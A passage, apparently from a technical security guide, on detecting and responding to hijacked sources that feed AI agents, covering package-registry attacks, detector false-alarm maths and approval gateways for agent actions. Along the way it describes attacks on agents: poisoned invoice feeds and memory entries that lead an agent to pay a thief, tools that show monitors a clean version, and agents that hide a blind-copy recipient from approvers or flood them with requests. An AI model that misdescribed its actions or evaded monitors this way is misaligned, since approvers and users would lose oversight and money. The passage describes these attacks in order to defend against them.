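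Agent-Sentry would probably not stop the thief in the supplier example, because the agent reads an invoice, looks up an account and makes a payment, as it does every month. If the operator classes the feed as trusted, one of the hand-written tests counts the new account number as evidence of legitimate behaviour because it was copied exactly from a trusted source. If the feed is untrusted, the number may reach the language model, which checks for commands or claims of authority that don't belong in the text, but the thief's record contains neither. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that the language model check won't reliably catch a false invoice that looks like a real one.

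The allowlist includes the supplier's old account number but not the new one, so a company could detect the theft by using the list more strictly and holding every payment to an unlisted account. The system also relies on the agent's model to report where each value came from. It checks these reports against the source texts, but an attacker who misleads the model may still corrupt some reports.

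### A source captured before the baseline began

All four signals depend on a baseline from an honest source. Kaplan compares this with security software for ordinary computers, which treats a machine as clean when it is installed and looks for later changes. If the source was compromised before monitoring began, the monitor records the attacker's behaviour as normal. A customer who first installed dforge-mcp during the half hour when its malicious version was the latest would have pinned the malware, and the later clean version would have triggered the alarm.

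A defender can reduce this risk by building the baseline from evidence older than the connection. For the supplier, this might be a signed contract and several years of bank statements. For a package, the registry usually keeps earlier versions, and the public signing log shows who published them. A new source without such a history needs closer checking when the company first approves it.

Waiting for a source to stabilize isn't always practical. Kraishan found that among the registry servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was less than a day, so a baseline taken at approval may be out of date within a day.

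### Slow drift and imitation

An attacker can also stay within the limits of a correct baseline. One form of rug pull that Shen and colleagues list is gradual drift, in which small changes that each look harmless together turn a safe tool into a dangerous one. Suppose a monitor flags any price that rises more than 5% above the previous month's. A captured supplier feed could raise its prices by 3% each month without triggering an alert, and after a year they would be 43% higher.

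The monitor needs two baselines. It compares each item with the last accepted version to catch sudden changes, and with the version a person originally approved to catch gradual ones. Someone has to renew that approval periodically, or legitimate changes will eventually cause constant alarms. Gradual changes don't help a thief who wants to replace an account number, because a payment to a slightly different number won't reach the thief's account.

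Both problems long predate language models. In 1987 Dorothy Denning proposed detecting intruders with statistical profiles of how people normally used a computer. These profiles had to adapt as people's work changed, so a patient intruder could retrain one by changing habits a little at a time. In the 1990s Stephanie Forrest and colleagues applied the idea to programs, profiling the short sequences of requests they make to the operating system. In 2002 David Wagner and Paolo Soto showed that an attacker could defeat this kind of detector with what they called a mimicry attack, which adds harmless requests until the attack resembles a normal sequence.

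Sequeira and Iqbal report the same limitation in Agent-Sentry. An attack that follows a familiar sequence of actions and seems to match the user's request may pass all three layers. They suggest adding facts from outside the learned behaviour, such as spending limits and the user's role. More generally, a monitor should watch the fields an attacker must change to reach the goal. The thief can copy the supplier's publishing hours, file format and writing style, but has to change the account number to receive the money.

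### A clean version for the monitor

A source may also behave differently when someone is checking it. Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe a malicious tool that passes review because its definition and early behaviour are harmless, then changes at a certain time or under certain conditions. Scanners that read only definitions and settings can't observe this change. A server could also recognize a scanner by its network address or access token and send it the approved definition while sending the agent a different one.

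The two views can also differ by accident. Bharti found 747 stored verdicts about descriptions that the registry no longer published. In 379 of these cases, the description was already out of date when the scanner judged it, because the scanner's copy of the registry had fallen behind.

The most direct defence is to check the exact content the agent receives, just before the agent uses it. In the supplier's case, the payment program should compare the account number in the payment order with the baseline. A separate monitor that downloads the feed each night might receive the old number while the agent receives the new one. Probes such as those in *ProbeID* should resemble ordinary calls, or a hostile server may learn to answer them correctly.

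Several customers can also compare the hashes they received from the same source. Shen and colleagues recommend a permanent public log of every version of a tool, which would allow this comparison if clients refused any version not in the log. An attacker would then have to publish the harmful version where everyone could inspect it. This works for tools and packages that many people share. It works less well for a supplier's bank details, which may go to only a few customers. If a thief sends all of them the same false account number, the hashes will match and comparing them won't reveal the fraud.

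## Measuring detection and the cost of false alarms

A monitor that holds every changed account number or tool definition will mostly hold legitimate changes, and someone has to review each one. Before setting a threshold, a company needs to estimate how many of its alarms will be real and what it loses by acting on false ones.

### The chance that an alarm is real

The detection rate *d* is the share of captured changes that the detector flags. The false-alarm rate *f* is the share of harmless changes that it flags. The base rate *p* is the share of all changes that come from a captured source. Alarms come from both groups, so Bayes' rule gives

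P(captured | alarm) = dp ÷ (dp + f(1 − p)).

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 1 in 100,000, *d* is 95% and *f* is 1%. Out of 10 million changes, 100 are captures, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 9,999,900 harmless changes, which is 99,999. Only about 0.1% of the alarms are real, or roughly one for every 1,050 false ones.

Raising the detection rate barely helps, because even perfect detection would leave 1,000 false alarms for each real one. The false-alarm rate and the base rate matter far more. The table keeps the detection rate, *d*, at 95%.

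| Base rate | Alarms that are real, if f = 1% | Alarms that are real, if f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Coding agents install so many packages that even a low false-alarm rate creates a lot of work. Bloom Security estimates that they install close to 350 packages a month on each developer's machine, Help Net Security reported. For 500 developers, that is about 175,000 installs a month. A false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 1,750 false alarms, and reviewing each for ten minutes would take about 290 hours, nearly two people's full-time work.

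Many of those installs will repeat package versions the company has already installed, so it should decide once per version and reuse the answer. If the 175,000 installs covered 20,000 distinct versions, the same detector would raise about 200 false alarms, which would take 33 hours to review.

The assumed base rate also implies 1.75 captured installs a month. A company that has gone years without one should probably assume a lower rate, which makes each alarm even less likely to be real. But the rate changes over time. In the days after the keyv attack, when a worm was republishing hundreds of packages, an alarm on an npm release deserved much more attention than it would have a month earlier.

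### When an alarm is worth acting on

An alarm that is almost certainly false can still be worth acting on if the response is cheap. Let *L* be the loss that the response would prevent and *C* the cost of responding. Acting pays when

P(captured | alarm) × L > C.

With $500,000 at stake and the assumptions above, each alarm represents an expected loss of about $475. That justifies an automatic hold that costs $50 in delay and checking, but not a $1,000 interruption such as stopping a team's release while someone investigates.

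The same inequality gives the highest false-alarm rate at which each response is still worth its cost. That rate is about 9.5% for the $50 hold and about 0.47% for the $1,000 interruption. The acceptable rate for a detector therefore depends on the response it triggers. A company could use a sensitive threshold to trigger a cheap hold and a much stricter one to trigger anything that disrupts people's work.

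These calculations assume that the response always prevents the loss. If a person makes the final decision, the expected saving has to be multiplied by the chance that the person recognizes a real capture. A reviewer who catches one in ten reduces the $475 saving to about $47, which is less than the cost of even the $50 hold. False alarms therefore take up reviewers' time and also reduce the expected saving, because they get reviewers used to approving.

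### Likelihood ratios

Odds are often easier to work with. Each observation multiplies the odds of capture by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that observation if the source is captured divided by its probability if the source is honest.

An alarm from the example detector has a likelihood ratio of 95 (95% ÷ 1%), so it raises the odds of a hijack from 1 to 100,000 to about 1 to 1,050. A valid attestation has a ratio near 1 and barely changes the odds, because the hijacked releases of TanStack and keyv passed verification just as legitimate releases do.

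A new account number after 41 matching records has a ratio of about 42. If 1 in 100,000 of the supplier's records is fraudulent, the change raises the chance of capture to about 1 in 2,400. On a $20,000 invoice, the expected loss is about $8, which is hardly enough to justify a phone call. But the base rate for packages may be a poor guide to payments, since a thief who takes over a supplier's feed wants to change the account number. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of capture is about 4% and the expected loss is about $800. The company would also keep paying the thief until someone noticed, so the total expected loss is higher than the figure for the first invoice.

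Likelihood ratios from independent signals multiply. Suppose a release lacks its usual provenance, with a ratio of 90, and adds an install script, with an assumed ratio of 50. The combined ratio is 4,500, which turns odds of 1 to 100,000 into roughly 1 to 22. At those odds, the expected savings from an alarm would be many times the $1,000 cost of the interruption.

Two signals are independent here if one doesn't make the other more likely among honest releases, and the same holds among captured ones. Many pairs fail this test. In the Cline attack, the missing attestation and the change of publisher both resulted from one manual upload, and an honest maintainer who publishes by hand produces both too. Multiplying their ratios would count the manual upload twice. The new install script was separate evidence.

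### pnpm's rule against weaker provenance

The best-measured detector for hijacked releases is a setting in pnpm, a JavaScript package manager. pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* describes this setting, "no-downgrade", which refuses a version whose evidence of origin is weaker than that of earlier releases. Version 10 of pnpm ranks a trusted publisher as the strongest evidence, followed by provenance alone, then no evidence. It compares each stable version with all stable versions published earlier, regardless of version number.

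Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, tested the rule on real packages and on past attacks. With the rule on, pnpm could not install the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages (1.6%) or 76 of 997 recently updated packages (7.6%). All 16 were tools for building, checking or testing code.

Most of these failures had a harmless cause. Maintainers often fix an old version line by hand after the newer line has moved to automated publishing. One such manual fix, semver 6.3.1, caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages. A maintainer published this security fix without provenance in July 2023, so pnpm blocks it as a "possible package takeover". *Trust policy downgrades*, from the documentation of aube, a tool with the same setting, also lists release shortcuts that skip the usual job.

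The rule blocks a much smaller share of releases than of installs. Across 18,225 stable npm releases, it would have blocked 83, or 0.46%, and 66 of those came from one package. One install in thirteen failed, because each install pulls in many dependencies and one blocked dependency stops the whole install. The 92 failed installs trace back to 34 releases. A vendor that quoted only the 0.46% would be accurate but would understate how often a team's installs could fail.

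To test detection, Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials, ten on npm and two on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. The rule flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, all from packages that had published provenance or similar evidence before the attack. In a wider census of npm attacks, only 17.5% of the attacked packages had published such evidence beforehand, and the rule flagged at most 12% of the malicious versions. It flagged none of the 119 versions that attackers published through a project's own trusted publisher.

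These figures give a likelihood ratio for an alarm of about 90 on the reconstructed attacks (41% ÷ 0.46%) and about 26 on the census. The honest and malicious releases come from different samples, so neither ratio is precise, but an alarm clearly raises the odds that a release is malicious. The ratio for no alarm is about 0.6 on the reconstructed attacks and 0.9 on the census, so passing the check lowers those odds only modestly.

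An attacker who knows about the rule can often avoid it. Santos-Grueiro estimates that the attackers could have got 15 of the 17 flagged releases past the rule by adding evidence, using the access they already had. pnpm checks that provenance exists but not that it names the right repository, so provenance from the attacker's own repository would have been enough for 13 of them.

### How users respond to pnpm's false alarms

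pnpm soon needed a way round its own rule. In *pnpm 10.22*, its lead maintainer, Zoltan Kochan, announced an option to exempt named packages or versions. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public repositories that had turned the rule on, and 37.1% of them exempted something. Of these, 994 exempted semver 6.3.1 by name, which is a sensible response to a known false alarm. But 290 repositories exempted whole packages.

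The axios attack shows why a broad exemption is dangerous. The maintainers published version 0.30.3 by hand, without provenance, so the rule blocks it. The attacker published 0.30.4 from the same account, also without provenance. A user who exempted all of axios after the first alarm would have installed 0.30.4 without a warning, whereas the rule would still have blocked it for a user who exempted only 0.30.3.

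A less strict rule has the same weakness. If pnpm compared each release only with others on its own version line, at most 59 of the 92 failed installs would succeed. The rule would also miss three of the 17 malicious releases it now catches, including axios 0.30.4. The evidence pnpm examines is identical for the two axios releases, so no threshold on that evidence can separate them. The attacker had changed the account's email address, and the registry recorded the new one, but an attacker could leave the address unchanged.

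Stronger attestation can create new false alarms. Newer versions of pnpm rank a release that a maintainer approved with a second factor above all others. If a project approves one release this way and then returns to its normal automated releases, pnpm treats each of those as a downgrade. Given the same day's packages, pnpm 12 failed seven installs that pnpm 10 completed, and five of those failures followed a one-off approval.

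Pinning the signer's full identity causes even more false alarms, because that identity includes the branch or tag the release came from, and many projects create a new tag for each release. Of 165 packages with at least two signed releases, 75.8% would have triggered an alarm at some point. Ignoring the branch and tag cuts this to 13.9%, but it would also have missed the attack on Red Hat's packages, in which the throwaway branch was the clue. Accepting any tag while still checking branches triggers an alarm for 30.3%. For an important package, a company could check how the project publishes and pin only the parts of the identity that stay the same.

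### Malware scanners

Scanners for malicious code have a longer record, and their published precision can be very misleading. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, ran 11 tools on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless npm packages. The table shows four of the results, and its last column applies the assumed base rate of 1 in 100,000.

| Scanner | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | False alarms per real one |
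|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, static mode | 98.7% | 85.5% | 1.2 | 87,000 |
| GuardDog | 89.9% | 2.5% | 37 | 2,700 |
| IntelGuard | 93.8% | 1.5% | 63 | 1,600 |
| SAP, decision tree | 65.6% | 0.07% | 960 | 105 |

Packj's static mode flags any package that uses sensitive functions, such as running a shell command. Most large packages do, so its alarm is almost worthless even though it catches nearly all the malware. IntelGuard, which gives a language model similar examples of known malware for comparison, had a precision of 98.2% in the benchmark, where almost half the packages were malicious. If only 1 in 100,000 packages were malicious, its precision would be about 0.06%.

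The SAP classifier looks best on this measure, but its ratio is based on only five false alarms. Guo and colleagues also report that its score fell from 87% to 39% between 2021 and 2023, as malware became simpler and harder to tell from ordinary code. They found that adding a noisy scanner to a good one can make the results worse, because the noisy scanner adds more false alarms than new detections.

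The harmless packages in this benchmark were the most popular on npm. Popular packages tend to set off more alarms than randomly chosen ones, so the false-alarm rates may be somewhat higher than they would be for npm packages in general. The malicious set includes impostor packages as well as hijacked ones, so the detection rates may not apply to hijacked releases of trusted packages.

Tests on live feeds are more informative than benchmarks. In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) ran a classifier on every package release they collected from PyPI over 80 days, with the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 1%. The classifier raised 246 true alarms and 1,210 false ones, so 16.9% of its alarms were real. It missed 108 malicious releases, for a detection rate of 69%, compared with about 95% on a standard benchmark.

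Precision reached 16.9% because malicious releases were relatively common in that feed, at about one in 350. The feed includes new packages from unknown publishers. Malicious releases are probably far rarer among updates to packages that a company already trusts, so the same detector would have correspondingly lower precision there.

Montaruli and colleagues then retrained the classifier and tested it on a later feed of 91,949 releases over 37 days. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it found 180 of 216 malicious releases and raised 781 false alarms. At 0.1%, it found about 92 and raised about 81 false alarms. The stricter setting therefore found about half as many malicious releases but raised about a tenth as many false alarms, or about two a day for PyPI's maintainers. A detector that watches fewer sources can use a more sensitive setting without raising too many false alarms. For a large software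 company that monitored only the 1,596 packages it used, the researchers chose a 10% setting, which produced 1.24 false alarms a day.

Without this kind of tuning, false positives can end a scanning program. Montaruli and colleagues recount that PyPI began a malware-scanning pilot in 2020 and dropped it two years later because of the number of false positives. *CHASE* (2026) cites a survey in which people who run package managers named false positives as a major barrier to automatic scanning. According to research that *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) cites, PyPI scanners have had false-alarm rates of 15% to 30%, analysts faced more than 4,000 false alerts a week, and some organizations turned their tools off in response.

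Detectors can achieve low false-alarm rates and still miss many attacks. *MalGuard* (2025) reports a scan of 64,348 PyPI packages that flagged 144, of which 113 were malicious. Of the 31 false alarms, 25 were users' test demos and six were pranks. The false-alarm rate was only about 0.05%, but the researchers reviewed only the flagged packages, so the result doesn't show how many malicious ones the tool missed.

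### Content checks inside an agent

Checks on the text an agent reads face the same trade-off. Louck had a language model score items in an agent's memory from 0 to 100 for how malicious they looked, and blocked those that reached a threshold. The test used three models, 81 attacks with laundered text and 27 legitimate actions.

| Blocking threshold | Legitimate actions blocked, of 27 | Attacks that succeeded, of 81 |
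|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 0 |
| 5 | 18 | 3 |
| 20 | 4 | 15 |
| 50 | 3 | 18 |
| 75 | 0 | 21 |
| 100 | 0 | 45 |

The judge stopped every attack only when it blocked everything. At the lowest tested threshold that allowed all the legitimate actions, 25.9% of the attacks got through. Laundered text and honest text both look harmless, so moving the threshold only trades missed attacks for false alarms, or the reverse. Only 27 legitimate actions were tested, so the false-alarm rate could still be around 10% even when none were blocked.

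A threshold that works with one model may fail with another. In a separate test of eight models, each judging its own memory, Claude Opus 4.1 stopped all the harmful actions with no drop in ordinary tasks completed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also stopped them all, but its completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 96% to 81%. GPT-5 flagged nothing. An operator who switches models has to measure both error rates again.

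The check for standing, which tests whether a publisher is entitled to make a claim about a subject, raises far fewer alarms. Louck and colleagues ran it on 645 pairs of real package descriptions and product listings, and it flagged six (0.9%). Five were on npm. Three of those were genuine claims about another package, such as a package's claim to be faster than a rival, and the other two came from confusion over names. None of the five affected which package the agent chose.

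The harm from false alarms depended on how the system responded to them. Deleting every package's description would have changed 12.7% of honest choices on one model and 21.0% on another. Deleting only the sentence that a separate model picked out as suspect changed 0.9% and 2.6%, or 12 choices in all. The researchers read those 12 and found four worse than before, six neutral and two better, so a count of changed decisions overstates the harm. The affected publishers lost more, since the descriptions that lost a sentence kept only 28% to 42% of their text.

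Louck and colleagues also ran the standing check with a second model on 600 of the pairs. The two models flagged six and four pairs, so their false-alarm rates were similar, but only two of those pairs were flagged by both. So a list of exemptions built for one detector may not suit its replacement.

Neither the judge sweep nor the standing tests involved a captured source, so their detection rates don't show how often either check would catch one.

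Checks that trace copied text can raise more false alarms. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng et al., 2026) tested a gate that compares an agent's outgoing data with text the agent read earlier. The gate refused at least one step in six of 11 harmless file-processing tasks, because such tasks often require copying text from one file to another.

### Testing a detector

Published rates are only a starting point, because a company's sources, agents and reviewers will differ from those studied. The company can measure most of what it needs in four steps.

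1. **Stage captures.** Have testers take over a source with the owner's consent, or set up a dummy supplier and hijack that. Every identity check must pass, or the exercise tests spoofing instead. The captures should cover stolen accounts, altered builds, lapsed names and poisoned records, and some testers should know how the detector works. When Montaruli and colleagues rewrote malicious packages to evade their classifier, its detection rate fell from 95% to 24%. Training on such rewrites restored it to 87%.
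2. **Replay harmless updates.** Use updates from after the period that supplied the baseline, and make sure they include awkward cases such as a supplier's real change of bank or a hand-published security fix. In one of their tests, Louck and colleagues had no false alarms on 30 honest cases, but they point out that none of the 30 mentioned a competitor, so the check had nothing to flag.
3. **Time the response.** Record when the source published the change, when the alarm went off and when the agent first used the content. An alarm after the payment is a miss for the purpose of preventing loss. In Santos-Grueiro's reconstructed attacks, the malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, so a scan that runs once a day would often finish after the damage was done.
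4. **Include the reviewers.** Mix staged captures into the normal queue without marking them, and count how many the reviewers approve. This measures the whole process rather than the software alone.

A test with no misses doesn't prove that the detector never misses. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *m* gives

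m ≈ 3 ÷ n.

If a detector detects all 60 staged captures, its miss rate is below about 5%, at 95% confidence. Showing a miss rate below 1% takes 300 staged captures without a miss.

The same rule applies to false alarms. If an interruption costs $1,000, the highest acceptable false alarm rate is 0.47%. To show that a detector stays below that rate, a company needs about 640 harmless updates with no alarm. For a rate of 0.1%, it needs 3,000. Replaying old updates is easy, so the company can collect enough for packages and tools. A single supplier's feed might take decades to produce that many, so the company would have to pool updates from its suppliers.

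The trials must also be independent. Testing sixty versions of the same account-number swap reveals little more than testing one. The census of npm attacks covered 1,654 packages, but many of them came from a few large campaigns. Earlier evidence existed for 17.5% of the packages, and when Santos-Grueiro allowed for this clustering, the 95% interval around that figure ran from 6.5% to 43.9%. A company that stages captures should therefore count distinct methods of attack, not repetitions, when it calculates *n*.

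## Responding to an alert: delay, independent confirmation and fresh approval

When the monitor flags the supplier's new account number, the company doesn't yet know whether the supplier has changed banks or a thief has taken over the feed. Most alarms are false, so it makes sense to start with the response that takes the least effort and go further only if the doubt remains.

| Response | When it fits | Main cost |
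|---|---|---|
| Hold the item | Every alarm | One task stops until someone decides |
| Wait | Public software that many outsiders inspect | Fixes arrive late |
| Ask independent parties | A fact that others also know, such as who owns a bank account | Setting up the parties and checking with them |
| Ask the user | Too few independent parties, or an action nobody can reverse | The user's attention |
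| Revoke trust and undo the damage | Strong evidence of capture | Days or weeks of work |

A hold should cover only the flagged item. The agent can keep paying other suppliers, and a software build can continue with the previous version of a flagged package. But the agent shouldn't automatically pay a held invoice into the supplier's old account, because an honest supplier may have closed it.

### Minimum release age

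A minimum release age makes a package manager ignore any version younger than a set limit. If the limit is three days and a project released version 4.2.0 yesterday, the package manager installs the previous version. If someone finds malware in 4.2.0 and the registry removes it within the three days, the user never receives it. The method doesn't depend on attestations, so it also works against a hijacked release whose build record is perfect.

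According to *package managers need to cool down* (2026), pnpm and Yarn added the setting in September 2025, Bun in October and npm in February 2026. Dependabot, GitHub's service for proposing dependency updates, has waited three days by default since July 2026.

Such a wait would have outlasted most known attacks. Of the 41 malicious releases that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed, a one-day wait would have blocked 36 and a seven-day wait 40. The remaining release has no known removal time. The other 40 were all removed within 2.5 days, so a three-day wait would have blocked as many as a seven-day one.

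The 2026 incidents fit this pattern. Cline's malicious release lasted about eight hours, and dforge-mcp's was the latest version for 36 minutes. Help Net Security's *Red Hat npm packages compromised in new Mini Shai-Hulud malware wave* reports that Red Hat removed most of its infected packages within two hours. Published accounts give no exact end time for the keyv and TanStack releases, but a three-day delay would very probably have covered both.

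Recommended limits differ. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* supports three days with a review of 21 widely reported incidents. Tassio (2026) recommends eight, based on how long it took to detect the npm malware in GitHub's advisory database. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that the early Dependabot users it examined most often chose seven days, which accounted for 64.3% of the configurations with a general delay.

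All these figures come from attacks that somebody noticed, so they are weak evidence about well-hidden ones. GitHub concedes that waiting does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system. The exception for compromised build systems seems too broad, since TanStack's was compromised and researchers still found the malware within half an hour.

pnpm's rule against weaker provenance flags all five releases that a one-day wait would have let through, so using both would have stopped all 41. But pnpm also lets users exempt releases above a certain age from the provenance rule. If that age is no longer than the waiting period, the rule checks only packages that the user has exempted from the wait, because every other release is too old to be checked by the time it can be installed. Santos-Grueiro found this mistake in 157 of the 588 repositories that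 set both.

By default, recent versions of pnpm install only releases that are at least one day old, but they accept a younger release if no suitable version is old enough. This exception doesn't apply when the user sets the limit explicitly. A company whose agents install packages should therefore set the limit itself, in a file the agents can't edit.

### Late fixes and the first user

The main drawback of waiting is that security fixes arrive late. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) explains that Dependabot avoids this by delaying only routine updates and proposing security updates immediately. However, GitHub's *Tame Dependabot* (2024) warns that this works only if the repository has security updates turned on. With a package manager, the user has to exempt an urgent fix from the delay by hand, preferably by naming the exact version.

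Holding back releases with weak provenance can also delay fixes. On April 29, 2026, the maintainers of uuid, a popular npm package, published a security fix by hand as version 13.0.1, and pnpm's provenance rule blocked it. They released the fix again through their trusted publisher on May 4. Users on that version line who kept the rule on without an exemption got the fix five days late.

A more basic objection to waiting periods is that somebody has to install a release first. Willison (2026) calls them probably the best current defence, but says they rely on the hope that attacks will be "spotted by someone else". If everyone waited three days, the first victims might simply appear three days later.

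Even if every user waits before running a release, scanners can inspect it in the meantime. Kurmi (2026), of StepSecurity, reports that the company's automated package analyser detected the TanStack attack. This is a vendor describing its own product, but the company also flagged the Cline release quickly. Scanners don't recognize all malware, however. The PyPI classifier that Montaruli and colleagues tested on a live feed missed almost a third of malicious releases, and for attacks like those, universal waiting might only postpone discovery.

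The supplier's feed has no outside scanners, so if the company waits a week without contacting anyone, it will probably learn nothing. The wait is useful if the company also uses contact details from before the change to tell someone at the supplier that it is about to start paying a new account.

### Confirmation by several parties

Louck's monitor for agent memory, TMA-NM, accepts a value from an untrusted origin if at least *k* independent trusted parties confirm it (*k* = 2 by default). To test this rule, Louck let an attacker take over some of the confirming parties and have them endorse a malicious value. The table shows how often the attack succeeded across three models when the monitor counted each party separately and when it counted parties that shared a domain as one.

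| Compromised parties | Required confirmations (*k*) | Simple count | Shared domains merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Two independent | 2 | 67% | 67% |
| Two with a shared upstream source | 2 | 67% | 0% |
| Two independent | 3 | 0% | 0% |

The zeros for one compromise at *k* = 2 and two at *k* = 3 follow from arithmetic, so they mainly confirm that the monitor counts correctly. The 67% is probably the share of cases in which the model attempted the malicious action, since the monitor would not block it once two independent parties had endorsed the value.

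The result for a shared upstream source matters most in practice. If two services copy the same database, both will repeat any false entry in it, and a simple count treats them as two independent confirmations. TMA-NM counts them as one, but only if it has a record of the connection. Louck names hidden dependencies as the remaining risk.

A rough calculation shows how much they matter. Suppose each party has a probability *q* of being compromised, and a shared dependency has a probability *c* of compromising all of them at once. The chance that *k* parties all endorse a false value is

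c + (1 − c)qᵏ.

With *q* = 1% and *c* = 0.1%, the chance is about 0.11% for two parties and 0.10% for three, so adding a third party hardly helps. Removing the shared dependency cuts the chance for two parties to 0.01%.

In the supplier's case, the company's own registry isn't independent of the feed if it copies the feed every night, because it will then contain the thief's number the next morning. The bank that holds the new account is a better source if it can say whether the account belongs to the supplier. A phone call to the supplier's finance director would expose a thief who has only a clerk's session. Strictly, though, the call wouldn't be independent confirmation under Louck's definition, because the director and the feed belong to the same administrative domain.

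The company may therefore have only one qualifying party. With *k* = 2 and one party available, TMA-NM approved none of the legitimate actions automatically and referred them to the user, who could take the phone call into account. Louck recommends *k* = 2 for routine, reversible actions, a higher threshold for large or irreversible ones, and the user's fresh authorization for the most dangerous. No one has yet measured how often two independent parties exist for everyday actions.

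### A rule for changed values from trusted sources

Raising *k* does not protect the supplier's payment under the published algorithm, because the algorithm allows a value from a trusted tool before it counts any confirmations. A company could fix this with a revised rule. Let *v* be the proposed value and *b* the last value the company accepted for the same field.

1. If no untrusted item supports *v*, and either *v* = *b* or the field isn't high-stakes, allow the action.
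2. Otherwise, allow it if at least *k* independent parties confirm *v*. The source that supplied *v* doesn't count, and neither does any party that shares a domain with it.
3. Otherwise, allow it if the user has freshly authorized this exact action.
4. Otherwise, deny it.

High-stakes fields would include payees, passwords and permissions. A field with no accepted value yet, such as a new supplier's account number, counts as changed. When the company accepts *v*, *v* becomes the new *b*, so one mistaken acceptance also lets later payments through.

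Louck's algorithm would also allow any action this rule allows, so the proof that untrusted items can't authorize an action without confirmation still applies. Louck's experiments don't cover the revised rule, so a company would have to measure its effect on ordinary work.

The number of extra confirmations depends on how often honest sources change their important values. Suppose a company has 500 suppliers that each send one invoice a month and change banks once every five years. Confirming every payment would require 6,000 checks a year. The revised rule would require about 100, plus one for each new supplier. At 20 minutes per check, those 100 would take about 33 hours a year instead of 2,000.

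### Independent rebuilding

For software, an independent rebuilder can act as a confirming party. It fetches the source code listed in the package's build record, builds it on its own machines and publishes the result. SLSA describes two ways to use the rebuilt copy. A company can install it instead of the original, which protects the company if the original build system is compromised. Or the company can compare the two copies and hold the package if they differ.

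Comparing the published package with an independent rebuild would have exposed the TanStack malware, because the rebuilder doesn't share the poisoned cache. But this check works only for reproducible builds, in which the same source always produces the same file.

Rebuilding fails when the source itself is malicious, as it was for keyv. The AsyncAPI malware was also in the source, added in a single commit described in Semgrep's *Miasma v3 Hit 4 AsyncAPI Packages* (2026), so a rebuild would have reproduced it.

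Ten rebuilders that use the same repository can provide ten confirmations of the build, but they count as only one confirmation of the source code under the rule for shared upstream sources. To confirm the source code, someone such as a second maintainer or an outside reviewer must examine the change itself.

### Approving the exact action

When too few parties can confirm a value, the user has to decide. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, argue that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval and the approval names exactly the action that then runs. European payment rules already require something similar. The code a payer enters must be tied to the amount and payee, and changing either invalidates the code.

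Their reference design, ASU, puts a gateway between the agent and its tools:

1. The agent proposes a tool call. The gateway converts the call to a standard form, computes its digest and stores it.
2. The gateway sends a card to the user's phone that lists every argument. It generates the card from the stored call and puts any explanation from the agent in a separate box marked as untrusted.
3. If the user approves, the phone signs a message containing the digest, an approval number and a random value.
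4. The gateway checks the signature, marks the approval as used and runs the stored call. If the agent has sent different arguments in the meantime, the gateway refuses them.

Simulated attacks in which an agent changed the arguments after approval or reused an old approval always succeeded when approvals covered only a session, and never succeeded against ASU. Of the eight approval mechanisms in existing agent frameworks that Kodathala and colleagues could test for this protection, four let someone change the action after the user had approved it.

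The approver also has to see the real action. In one test, an agent sent a report to the user's boss with a blind copy to an attacker, and its description left out the copy. All 15 current language models tested as approvers accepted the action when they saw that description, but refused it when they saw a card showing the actual action with both recipients. Across 23 attacks, the models caught 30% from the agent's description and 98% from the card. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because of placeholder text in the test messages. Without the refusals caused by that text, the rate would have been about 2%.

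The card helps only if the approver relies on it. In AgentDojo tests where the agent lied about its actions, a simulated approver who compared the card with the task let attacks succeed 3% of the time, compared with 54% when given the agent's description instead. The card made no difference for a simulated approver who believed the agent's explanation until the researchers removed that explanation, which cut the rate to 5%.

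The theft from the supplier is harder to catch because the agent reports the payment accurately. The card would show the supplier's name, the amount on a genuine invoice and the thief's account number. The user also needs to see why the monitor raised an alarm, so the card should include the old account number, the 41 records that listed it and which confirmation is missing. It should also give a phone number from the original contract, because one from the captured feed might connect the user to the thief.

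### How many requests an approver can handle

An attacker who can keep asking will eventually find the approver careless. If the approver wrongly accepts a malicious request with probability *p*, the chance of at least one mistake in *n* requests is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each request has a 20% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 49% with three requests and 99% with 20. In five of the frameworks that Kodathala and colleagues examined, an agent could raise 20 approval requests in a single turn.

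ASU allows one pending request per session and blocks the agent after three denials. In simulations, these and other limits cut the success rate of flooding from 100% to between 45% and 60%, which is still far too high for payments. A company could respond to the first denial by requiring independent confirmation of the disputed value, so that repeating the request doesn't help.

Even harmless approval requests wear people down. Kodathala and colleagues simulated sessions of ten tasks in which each request made the next approval more likely. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the system asked about everything and 62% when it asked about nothing. When it asked only about amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, mostly through actions that the policy allowed without asking.

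The study used assumed rates of fatigue and tested no people, so its results don't show how many requests a real approver can handle. A company that tests its reviewers with staged captures can check whether they miss more captures on busy days.

### Revoking access and tracing the damage

Once the company has good evidence that the source has been captured, it should stop accepting anything from it, including its confirmations of other values. It should also isolate any machine that ran the source's code before issuing new credentials, because malware still running there could steal those too. Uninstalling a malicious package may not remove the malware. The TanStack malware also wrote itself into the settings of Claude Code and VS Code, so it ran again when someone opened the project (Borecraft, 2026).

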